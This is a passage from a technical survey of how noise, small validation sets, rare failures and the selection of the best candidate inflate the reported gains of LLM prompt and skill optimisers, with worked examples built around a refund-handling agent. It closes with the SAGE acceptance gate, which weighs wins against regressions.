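Regressions weigh heavily in this test. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, optimised prompts for a panel of three model judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim. On 120 held-out cases, one set of prompts solved seven that the original had failed and lost none. The gain was only 5.8 points, less than half that of the refund skill, but the two-sided p-value was 0.016. On the same two-sided basis the refund skill has 0.18. (Ji's result no longer passes the 0.05 limit after a correction for the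 seven alternatives that Ji tried.)

### Noise from the cases and noise from rerunning them

A score varies for two reasons. Another draw of cases might be easier or harder, and the same agent might handle the same request differently the next time. If the agent runs K times on each case, the variance of its average score is

(V + S/K) / n

where V is the variance of the success rate from case to case, and S is the average variance between runs on one case. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

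If the agent always solves 31 of the 40 refund requests and never solves the other nine, S is zero, and a hundred reruns would produce the same 31 successes each time. If every request instead has a 77.5% chance of success, V is zero, and ten runs on 40 cases estimate the success rate as precisely as one run on 400. Miller works through an example between these extremes, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one run per case, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

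When comparing two procedures, V and S describe the case-by-case differences instead. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from the choice of questions and the noise from reruns for many pairs of models, and found that rerun noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from reruns. It was about a sixth as large as the rerun error for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

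Averaging over reruns can therefore make much smaller differences detectable. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, two models that each solve about half need to differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this to eight points, and pairing with averaged reruns lowers it to between two and four. Wang compared models rather than prompts, but averaging should also help when comparing a seed prompt with its edited version, because the two are more like closely related models than unrelated ones.

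Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, can reduce rerun noise without reducing total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found similar total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions, which reruns cannot reduce. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical runs. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, used a temperature of zero for a model that rewrites optimisation problems into a form that standard software can solve. Over three runs on the same 64 problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

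A developer can estimate rerun noise by calculating the variance between runs separately for each case and then averaging, as Wang does. This is much more precise than measuring the spread of the total scores over a few runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual cases.

If a new case costs no more than another run on an old one, it is better to add new cases. With a fixed budget of B = nK runs (n cases, K runs each), the variance of the estimate is (KV + S)/B, where V is the variance between cases and S is the variance between runs on the same case. This is lowest at K = 1. Reruns make sense when new cases are expensive, for example because a person has to work out what the shop's policy requires. If a new case costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per case is about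 √(c·S/V), which is six when c = 9 and S = 4V.

### How many cases a given gain requires

Miller gives a formula for planning a comparison. To detect a true gain of δ, the number of cases should be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the case-by-case difference / δ²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. When each version runs once per case and either solves it or fails, the variance is d − δ², where d is the share of cases on which the two versions get different results. For the refund skill, d is 9/40, or 22.5%.

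| True gain | Separate sets, cases in each | Same cases, d = 22.5% | Same cases, d = 10% | Same cases, d = 22.5%, ten runs per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8,800 | 4,400 | 1,950 | 1,230 |
| 5 points | 1,370 | 700 | 310 | 200 |
| 10 points | 330 | 170 | 70 | 50 |

The table assumes a seed that solves 65% of cases, independent cases and a single candidate. The last column also assumes that the standard error from the choice of cases is half the standard error from reruns, which is close to the upper end of what Wang typically found on MATH500. The smallest numbers are rough because the formula uses an approximation that works better for large sets. A developer who only wants to detect an improvement, not a decline, can use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer cases.

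Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. With 40 cases and d at 22.5%, the shop has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 19 points. If the refund skill's true gain is 12.5 points, the shop would need about 105 cases for the same chance, and with 40 it would miss the gain more often than not. Mitra and Mahmud's prompts gained 5.2 points on average on test cases. Their validation sets mostly had about 25 to 30 cases, far too few to detect a gain of that size in any one run. A developer who finds no significant difference on a set that small learns very little about whether the edit works.

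### Results at particular sizes

Ji gives an example of how little a very small set can distinguish. The optimiser worked with 24 development cases, and two of the prompt sets it produced each solved 16 of them. On the 120 held-out cases, these two sets scored 59.2% and 50.8%, a difference of 8.3 points.

Chance alone could explain the tie, which Ji attributes to severe overfitting. On 24 cases, a difference of 8.3 points is two cases. If the two versions got different results on a fifth of all cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores on 24 cases would be about nine points, so a tie would not be surprising even on cases the optimiser had never used. The true difference may also be smaller than 8.3 points, because that figure is the gap between the best and worst of eight versions on the held-out cases, and repeated runs of the original prompts on those cases varied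 by about 3.3 points.

Chen and colleagues varied the size of the validation set for their system, which writes memory notes from failed attempts. After each pass through the training problems, if validation accuracy has fallen below its previous best, the system restores the notes that achieved that best. When they enlarged the validation set from 8 to 64 problems, test accuracy rose from 95.3% to 97.4% and the generalisation gap fell from 4.7 to 1.0 points.

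The rise in accuracy is little more than one problem in a test set of 64. The fall in the gap is partly due to the small number of validation problems in the smaller set. A test accuracy of 95.3% and a gap of 4.7 points imply that the notes chosen with that set solved all eight of its problems. Notes with a true success rate of 95.3% would do that about two times in three (0.953⁸ = 0.68) without any overfitting. An eight-problem set cannot produce a score between 87.5% and 100%, so the gap would often be several points whatever the optimiser did.

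In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) used three prompts to extract the same facts from hospital discharge notes. A program rewrote one prompt where its results kept differing from those of the other two. Agreement between the prompts was almost the same on the 150 notes used for the rewriting and on 150 held-out notes, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on both sets. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

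150 is not necessarily a safe number. The program made only two rounds of changes, so it had little opportunity to overfit. Each note also supplied 17 answers for the comparison, far more data than a single pass or fail. Kappa measures whether the prompts agree, not whether they are right, so a rewrite that taught the third prompt a mistake the other two already made would have raised it. The median was 0.65 on a sample of 5,000 notes, so the results from the two small sets were closer to each other than to the result from the larger sample.

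### Failures too rare to appear

A small validation set may contain no example of a rare failure. If a failure occurs in a share q of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate when n cases show no failure. This limit is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

Suppose that in 40 validation cases the refund agent never paid a customer who was not entitled to the money. At 95% confidence, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of this mistake at 7.5%, and the exact figure is 7.2%, so the agent could still be making it in about one request out of 14.

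The same calculation gives the chance that a set contains no example of a particular type of case:

| Share of traffic | Chance that 40 cases contain none | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 2,995 |

Gift-card orders make up 5% of the shop's traffic, so about one in eight random sets of 40 requests would contain none. Rerunning the agent ten times on the same 40 requests would not have helped, because none of them was a gift-card order.

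The refund skill skips the balance check on every gift-card order, so one such case would have been enough to expose the fault. A less consistent fault is harder to find. If the agent skipped the check on only half of these orders, the fault would affect 2.5% of requests, and 36% of random 40-case sets would contain no instance of it. To show with 95% confidence that the agent mishandles at most 5% of gift-card orders, the shop would need to test 59 of them without a failure. Collecting that many would take about 1,200 random requests, so the shop would do better to search its records for gift-card orders.

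### Extrapolating from near-failures

The 3/n rule treats every success alike, even though a request that the agent handled correctly once might go wrong in one run out of fifty. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each query's chance of failure to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. For each query they estimate an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They either calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, or run the query many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

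The forecast then works as follows:

1. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, and estimate for each what share of all queries would score higher.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

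Suppose the refund shop does this for a mistake such as sending money to the wrong account. This example uses two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short. One request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, a ratio of two thirds. On a straight line, every further factor of ten multiplies −ln p by two thirds again, giving 3.1 for one request in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000. These correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%. From 1,000 requests, the shop would predict that the riskiest request in 100,000 fails about one time in eight, even if none of the 1,000 had gone wrong.

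Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast risk across 10,000 to 90,000 simulated deployment queries. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a plain count of failures would often have been zero, which gives no estimate.

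The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test it under any other condition. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that the highest scores must stay close to the straight line well beyond the range of the evaluation set, and that the evaluation set must include the kinds of query that carry the most risk in deployment. If one of these kinds turns up in deployment but is too rare to appear in the evaluation set, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

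Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled "toxic", and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast underestimated the highest risk. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its risks follow the line more closely. They argue that a better forecaster would not be enough, because no method can predict the scores of rare inputs from common ones if the two are unrelated.

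The gift-card fault is of this kind, because gift-card orders are not an extreme version of the requests in the validation set. An order for headphones gives the agent no balance to check, so the shop can rerun that request any number of times and get no hint of what happens with a gift card.

Other methods estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to one known input. In its overview of recent work, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates studies of rare inputs from studies of rare events in the model's random generation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) is a study of the second kind. Its method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to estimate the rate in the original. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of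 around one in 10,000. A set of 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer that rare. The shop could use such a method to estimate how often the agent skips a check on a particular gift-card request, but only after adding that request to its cases.

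## How choosing the best candidate inflates its validation score

The intervals and tests for a single score assume that nobody used the validation cases to choose the procedure. But the refund shop's optimiser scored ten candidates on the same 40 requests and returned the one with the highest score. A candidate chosen this way tends to have scored well partly by luck, so the 12.5-point gain probably overstates the real improvement.

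### The expected luck of the winner

Suppose all ten candidates are exactly as good as the seed. The measured gain of each is then noise around zero with a standard error of σ/√n, where n is the number of validation cases and σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between candidate and seed. For the refund skill, the standard error is 7.2 points. Any one candidate is as likely to score below the seed as above it, but the best of the ten almost always scores above it.

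To estimate how much, write each measured gain as σ/√n times a standard normal variable Z. Three steps give an upper limit on the expected value of the largest of k such variables:

1. For any positive t, e^(t·max Z) is at most e^(tZ₁) + … + e^(tZₖ), because it is one of the terms in that sum.
2. The mean of each term is e^(t²/2), so the mean of the sum is k·e^(t²/2). By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[max Z]) is no larger than the mean of e^(t·max Z). Taking logarithms gives E[max Z] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2.
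3. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k).

Selection inflation is therefore roughly

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k)

For the refund skill, this comes to 7.2 × 2.15, or about 15 points, which is more than the observed gain. Giummarra and colleagues use the same formula as an order-of-magnitude guide, not a threshold.

The formula overstates the inflation when k is small. Step 1 replaces the largest term with the whole sum, and with few candidates the other terms make up much of that sum. Statisticians have tabulated the exact expected maximum of k independent normal draws, which gives these figures for a standard error of 7.2 points:

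| Equally good candidates | Formula | Exact expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 22.0 | 18.1 |

A shop with ten candidates that have no real advantage should therefore expect the best one to show a gain of about 11 points. The refund skill showed a gain of 12.5 points. By the sign test, a single candidate with no advantage has a 9% chance of doing at least as well as seven wins and two regressions. If ten such candidates had independent results, the chance that at least one would do this well is 61% (1 − 0.91¹⁰).

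The formula also overstates the inflation because most candidates are not independent. Two versions of a skill that differ by one sentence will solve mostly the same requests, so together they count as little more than one try. All ten gains are also measured from the same seed score. If the noise comes from reruns and is equally large for every version, the seed contributes half the variance of each gain, and any two gains have a correlation of 0.5. The expected maximum is then multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it from 11.1 to 7.9 points.

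The seed's half of the noise shifts every candidate's gain by the same amount. If the seed happened to score one standard deviation (5.1 points) below its true rate, every gain would look 5.1 points larger, and the best of ten candidates with no real gain would appear to improve on the seed by about 13 points.

Subtracting 11 points from the refund skill's gain would not give its true value, because the calculation assumed that all candidates are equal. If they differ, the optimiser picks the winner partly on merit. Let the true gains of an optimiser's candidates have mean m and standard deviation τ, and let s be the standard error. With normal distributions, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is

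m + (observed gain − m) · τ²/(τ² + s²)

This estimate already allows for the selection. With m = 0 and s = 7.2 points, an observed gain of 12.5 points gives an estimated true gain of about 0.9 points if true gains typically differ by two points, 6.3 if they differ by as much as the noise, and 11.1 if they differ by 20 points. The shop would have to know from earlier runs which case applies.

The number of candidates also has to include every check against the validation set. *GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) derives the same √(2 log M) limit for image classifiers, where M is the number of training runs times the number of times the developer checks each run against the validation set. Ten runs checked 20 times each count as 200 candidates, even if the developer remembers comparing only ten models.

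### What the optimiser learns from each score

The ten candidates so far could all have been written before any was scored, but real optimisers write later candidates after seeing how earlier ones scored. If a sentence happens to suit a few of the 40 requests, the version containing it scores well and becomes the parent of the next version, so later versions can inherit the lucky sentence. SkillOpt's buffer of rejected edits adds to this effect because it also records how far each edit lowered the validation score.

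For K candidates fixed in advance, a guarantee follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each one and adding up the chances of failure. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write it as

Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2K·e^(−2ε²n)

With 40 cases and a 5% chance of failure, the margin ε is 21 percentage points for one candidate, 27 for ten and 36 for a thousand. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

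*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026), a simplified version of SkillOpt, states a bound for the skill that scores best on the validation set. The margin in this bound depends only on the number of cases and the chance that the bound fails. That is correct for a single skill chosen without looking at those cases, but for the best of K skills, the margin needs an extra ln K under the square root.

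When an optimiser uses the scores of the first two candidates to propose a third, the third candidate depends on the validation cases, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, restore a guarantee by counting the candidates that the optimiser could have proposed. If all the feedback it has received fits in b bits, that feedback can take at most 2ᵇ different values. Once the optimiser's random choices are fixed, each value leads to one particular candidate. The bound must cover all of these candidates, so the chance of failure it allows grows by a factor of up to 2ᵇ.

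For ten candidates on 40 cases, the margin depends heavily on what the optimiser receives after each one:

| Answer after each candidate | Candidates the bound must cover | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None until all ten are written | 10 | 27 |
| Accept or reject | 1,023 | 36 |
| The number of cases solved | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | 68 |
| The result on every case | about 10¹⁰⁸ | over 100 |

A margin of 68 points allows for the worst that any optimiser could do with the scores, and does not predict what an ordinary optimiser would do.

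Blum and Hardt constructed such a worst case for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit lists of yes-or-no answers and a public leaderboard displays their scores. Their attack needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 4,000 questions (n) and 400 submissions (k), it would score roughly 57%, while the best single random list would reach about 52%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the final list was no better than chance on 8,000 questions that the leaderboard did not use.

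No prompt optimiser works this way, but the attack shows how much faster scores can inflate when someone combines the candidates' answers instead of choosing the best candidate. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst possible bias from such attacks falls as the number of answer categories rises. A refund agent that can only pay, refuse or hand over to a colleague has three categories, so it is close to the most vulnerable case.

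Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The best score can then rise only a limited number of times, which keeps the number of possible score histories small. They add that this may explain why reusing held-out cases is often harmless in practice, because a person who uses them only to check whether the latest version is clearly better than the last is in effect following the Ladder. SkillOpt's gate applies the same rule without a margin, so a gain of one case is enough to pass.

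People who revise prompts by hand reuse cases too. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) reworded a planning prompt until GPT-4.1 solved 80% of ten tasks, then reworded another to lower its score until the model solved 30%. The higher-scoring prompt is an instruction to narrate a story in which the actions unfold, and the lower-scoring one is a conventional instruction to plan step by step. A reviewer could not tell from the prompts how much trial and error produced them. With ten tasks, each score has a standard error of roughly 14 points, and Silver did not run the prompts on other tasks, so nobody knows how much of the 50-point difference is real.

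### Reported gains against a simulated null

Giummarra and colleagues checked four optimisation runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash for selection inflation. For each run they took the case-by-case differences between the selected candidate and the seed and shifted them so that the average was zero. They then gave the differences random signs to simulate a candidate with no true advantage, repeated this for as many candidates as the optimiser had scored, and kept the best. After 20,000 repetitions they had a distribution of gains that selection alone would produce. All gains in the table are in points:

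| Run | Cases | Candidates | Observed gain | Median of null | 95th percentile of null | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, mathematics | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |

The two mathematics runs reported the same gain, and only one of them kept it. GEPA had scored three candidates on 100 problems, so six points was more than luck would usually give. SkillOpt had made 20 attempts on 50 problems, where six points is an ordinary result for candidates that change nothing. (The simulated medians are also within 0.2 points of the exact expected maximum, while the √(2 ln k) formula gives values between 1.2 and 2.1 points too high.)

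The edit itself caused the 6.2-point loss on HotpotQA. Selection inflation can make a useless edit look useful, but it can't make the edit harmful. This edit told the model to include attached qualifiers in its answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference answer was "8,211". The gate was too noisy to reject it. With a standard error of 3.2 points on 100 questions, an edit that truly lowers the score by 6.2 points has about a 1.5% chance of appearing to gain 0.8 or more. If all 20 candidates had been that harmful and had independent results, at least one would have passed the gate about a quarter of the time.

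Both HotpotQA gains were well below the median of the null, which assumes that all candidates are equal to the seed. Most of GEPA's candidates scored below the seed, so few of them could plausibly have scored highest, and chance raised the best score less. An optimiser whose candidates are mostly worse than the seed will produce smaller gains than the null. A gain below the null is weak evidence of improvement, but it does not prove that the edit is useless.

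The largest reversal came from the Qwen3.8-27B run described earlier, in which SkillOpt gained 15.6 points of F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) on 100 validation questions and lost 3.2 on the test questions. Giummarra and colleagues did not simulate a null for this run, but picking the best of 20 equal candidates is still unlikely to explain the validation gain. To produce 15.6 points on average, it would require the case-by-case differences to have a standard deviation of about 0.84, compared with 0.32 on DeepSeek, even though no single difference can exceed 1.

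The starting score is a more likely explanation. The starting skill's validation score was 20 points below the plain prompt's test score, which is too large a gap to be due to chance on 100 questions. The accepted edit may have fixed a problem in the starting skill that the plain prompt didn't have.

On competition mathematics, by contrast, gains carried over to the test set for Qwen as well. GEPA's prompt raised the share of correct test answers by 7.6 percentage points and SkillOpt's skill raised it by 3.6, though SkillOpt's gain is no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

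### The gate replayed on unchanged candidates

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, by Jiawei Zhou, Bo Peng and colleagues, tests selection on agents that repair computer systems (Terminal-Bench 2.1), serve customers (τ³-bench) and run business workflows (AutomationBench). They ran GEPA, SkillOpt and a third optimiser, SkillAdam, with the models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna. Every run started from the same hand-written skill, an instruction for the agent to check its work before it claims to have finished. The validation sets had 30 tasks each, except for Terminal-Bench, which had nine.

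Their *selection replay* estimates what each optimiser would have reported if all its candidates had been copies of the seed:

1. Use the seed's past runs to estimate, for each validation task, the probability that the seed solves it. The estimate is a distribution, since two or three runs leave much uncertainty.
2. Draw a probability for every task, and simulate one result per task for as many unchanged candidates as the optimiser scored.
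3. Apply the optimiser's own acceptance rule to these results and record the gain it would report.
4. Repeat 100,000 times, and count how often the simulated gain is at least as large as the real one.

SkillOpt and GEPA reported gains of 3 to 17 points with DeepSeek. Unchanged candidates matched or beat those gains in 56% to 94% of replays. SkillAdam reported larger gains of 20 to 40 points, but it adds up the margins from separate batches of about ten tasks, where passing one task by luck adds ten points. Unchanged candidates reached those gains in 25% to 88% of replays.

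In a single comparison, a gate that requires only a higher score accepted an unchanged candidate 24% of the time on Terminal-Bench, 39% on AutomationBench and 41% on τ³-bench. The rates differ because ties, which do not pass the gate, are more common on some benchmarks than others. The seed solves most Terminal-Bench tasks either nearly always or nearly never, so two runs on nine tasks get the same total about half the time. On τ³-bench, the outcomes of more tasks vary between runs, so ties are rarer and the acceptance rate is closer to 50%.

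The gains had mostly disappeared on new tasks. Two of the 18 runs returned the seed itself. The other 16 learned skills, each run three times on the test tasks, scored 0.1 points above the seed on average, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1.6. The nine DeepSeek skills ranged from 11.1 points below the seed to 2.7 above it. Wins and regressions show the same pattern for the ten skills from SkillOpt and GEPA:

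| | Wins | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Validation tasks | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| Test tasks | 8.9% | 6.9% |

The optimisers picked versions that had few regressions on the validation tasks, but these versions regressed more often on tasks that weren't used to pick them.

The replay needs qualifying because every SkillOpt and GEPA run with DeepSeek measured its gain against the lowest of the seed's two or three validation scores. The other scores were one to five tasks higher, which is about as much as the optimisers gained. When Jiawei Zhou and colleagues drew the starting score at random instead, the average simulated gain fell to between 0.6 and 2.3 tasks, and unchanged candidates reached the gains on τ³-bench in only 2% to 17% of replays. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from one unluckily low measurement of the seed, which is the shared noise in the correlation example above.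 A second run of the seed would have revealed this with little extra compute.

A small validation set can also hide real improvement. With GPT-6-Luna on AutomationBench, the SkillOpt and GEPA skills solved only one or two more of the 30 validation tasks than the seed, but they scored 5.6 and 4.2 points above it on the 120 test tasks. An acceptance rule strict enough to reject every candidate that scored well by luck might have rejected both skills.

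### Where validation gains held up

Yang and colleagues report far better results for SkillOpt. Across seven models, six benchmarks and three ways of running the agent, it was the best or equal-best method in all 52 combinations they tested. With GPT-5.5 in direct chat, the average test score over the six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3% with the optimised one. These scores come from test cases that the gate never used, so selection on the validation set cannot have inflated them. Yang and colleagues also plot training, validation and test scores for three benchmarks after each pass through the training data. The version selected on the validation set tended to do well on the test set too.

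For each benchmark, Yang and colleagues compared SkillOpt with whichever of six other methods had the highest test score. Choosing the rival this way gives its score some selection inflation of its own, which makes the comparison harder for SkillOpt than it looks. SkillOpt still led by an average of 5.4 points.

SkillOpt's headline figures may also be slightly inflated by selection. With GPT-5.5, they are 87.3% on SearchQA (question answering), 80.7% on SpreadsheetBench and 66.9% on LiveMathematicianBench. Each equals the highest test score in the paper's experiments with different optimiser settings on the default data split. The default settings scored 87.1%, 77.5% and 61.3% on that split. If the headline runs came from those experiments, choosing them by test score added 0.2 to 5.6 points. With its default settings, SkillOpt would still beat every competing method on all three benchmarks,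 and its gain on SpreadsheetBench would still be almost 36 points.

Older research on image recognition also found less overfitting than many had feared. Researchers had compared models on the same public test sets for years, so those sets had in effect become validation sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two of the best-known benchmarks, closely following the original procedure. All the models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. If later models had been ahead because they fit the old test set, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder.

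In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), the organisers had kept fresh test sets from the same source, and scores on them showed little sign of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had seen the same in a single Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions. The leading entries failed on roughly the same cases, so there were far fewer independent tries than submissions.

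Results are more mixed for tuning the settings of ordinary learning algorithms. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined runs from several earlier studies for choices that improved the validation score but worsened performance on new data. About 60% of the runs had none.

These findings are compatible with the failures on agent tasks. In the formula, a candidate's true gain depends on how τ, the real differences between candidates, compares with s, the noise in their scores. The studies differ in four ways, each of which affects either τ or s.

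**Set size.** Machine-learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 cases, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. With 10,000 validation requests, the refund shop's expected inflation from choosing among ten equally good candidates would fall from 11 points to 0.7. Giummarra and colleagues used 50 or 100 validation cases, and Jiawei Zhou and colleagues used nine or 30.

A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture. An agent that works through dozens of steps can get different results when it repeats the same task, which adds rerun noise to the task noise.

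Yang and colleagues measured their gains against an agent with no skill, whereas Jiawei Zhou and colleagues started from a hand-written 580-word skill that already contained good general advice. When they replaced that skill with the three words "Solve the task.", SkillOpt and GEPA raised GPT-6-Luna's test score on AutomationBench from 25.0% to 43.3% and 44.4% respectively, about the same level as they reached from the hand-written skill.

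Starting from a weak text helps only if a better text could raise the score. On τ³-bench, the three-word seed already did almost as well as the hand-written skill, and neither optimiser improved on the seed in the test, despite reported validation gains of 10.0 and 6.7 points. In GEPA's successful run on competition mathematics, the seed left clear room for improvement. GEPA's prompt solved 18 test problems that the seed had failed. The seed had given no readable final answer on 12 of them and a correct answer in the wrong format on the other six.

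A very small validation set can be enough when there is room for a large improvement. LiveMathematicianBench had 35 training problems, which implies about 18 for validation at SkillOpt's default proportions. A score on 18 problems has a standard error of about 11 points. The accepted skill beat no skill by more than 20 points on the test set, a difference large enough to detect despite that noise. Choosing between two good skills that differ by three points would be close to random on the same 18 problems.

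The refund shop's one-line seed has an obvious weakness, its needless requests for photographs, so a real improvement is plausible. But the shop's 40 validation cases are too few to show how much of the 12.5-point gain is real. They also couldn't have helped the optimiser choose a safer rule, because none of them involved gift cards. A candidate that checked gift-card balances would have had no advantage on these cases over one that skipped the check, and which of them scored higher would have depended on noise.

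## Acceptance rules that allow for noise and broken cases

The usual gate compares only the number of solved cases, so it would rate the refund skill the same as a skill with five wins and no regressions. The second skill would be safer, because it breaks nothing that used to work. Its record is also harder to get by luck. If each changed case were a coin toss, five wins out of five would happen one time in 32, while a record at least as good as the refund skill's would happen one time in 11.

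### Putting a price on regressions

SAGE, the gate that Wang and colleagues propose, uses the case-by-case record. It replaces SkillOpt's gate and leaves the rest of the optimiser unchanged. For each candidate it takes four steps:

1. It runs the current skill and the candidate on the same validation cases and counts the wins, w, and the regressions, ℓ.
2. It calculates w − λℓ, where λ is the number of wins needed to make up for one regression. The result must be positive, and λ is at least 1.
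3. It tests whether the wins are reliable. Let q be the true share of wins among the cases that change. The edit is worthwhile if q − λ(1 − q) is positive, which means that q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The p-value is the chance of w or more wins among w + ℓ changed cases if q is exactly at this break-even share. It must be below a chosen level α.
4. It divides ℓ by the number of cases that the current skill solves. This fraction must not exceed a cap, τ.

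If the candidate fails any of these conditions, the current skill stays. With λ, α and τ all set to 1, SAGE is the same as the usual gate.

For the refund skill, λ = 1 gives a break-even share of one half, and the p-value is 0.09, as in the coin-toss test. With λ = 2, the weighted gain is still positive (7 − 4 = 3), but the break-even share rises to two thirds, not far below the observed share of seven in nine. The p-value rises to 7,424/19,683, or 0.38. At α = 0.05, SAGE rejects the skill for both values of λ. With λ = 2, a candidate with two regressions would need 15 wins to pass, which is impossible here because the seed fails only 14 of the 40 cases.

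The test has to count w wins *or more*. One version of the paper's formula has "more than w", which contradicts the paper's own examples. Wang and colleagues write that p is 1 when no case changes, but "more than" would make it 0. They also treat eight wins with no regressions as significant, and five wins with three regressions as not significant. "More than" would give every record without regressions a p-value of 0, even one with a single win. The refund skill's p-value would drop from 0.09 to 0.02, and SAGE would accept the skill.

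SAGE needs no extra runs if the optimiser stores the current skill's result on each case, but it rejects good edits. If the refund skill's true rates of wins and regressions match the observed rates, the usual gate would keep the skill on about 94% of random 40-case sets, compared with about 37% for SAGE with λ = 1 and α = 0.05.

A regression in a single run may also be noise. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three identical runs of an agent on 51 tasks. The agent passed 30, 30 and 31 tasks, but 20 tasks changed their result between runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), rerunning the same agent on 45 hard tasks flipped a median of 13% of the results. At that rate, a second run of the refund shop's seed would change about five of the 40 results, and two or three of those changes would look like regressions, so the refund skill's two regressions could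 be noise.

### How much comes from accepting fewer edits

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's own gate on five benchmarks with each of four models, 20 settings in all. Both gates received the same number of proposed edits. The regression rate is the share of the cases solved by the current skill that an accepted edit breaks. The table gives the range of this rate over the four models and the average difference in final score.

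| Benchmark | Regression rate, usual gate | Regression rate, SAGE | SAGE's lead in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 12.8 points |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 15.4 points |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 2.6 points |
| ALFWorld | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 6.8 points |
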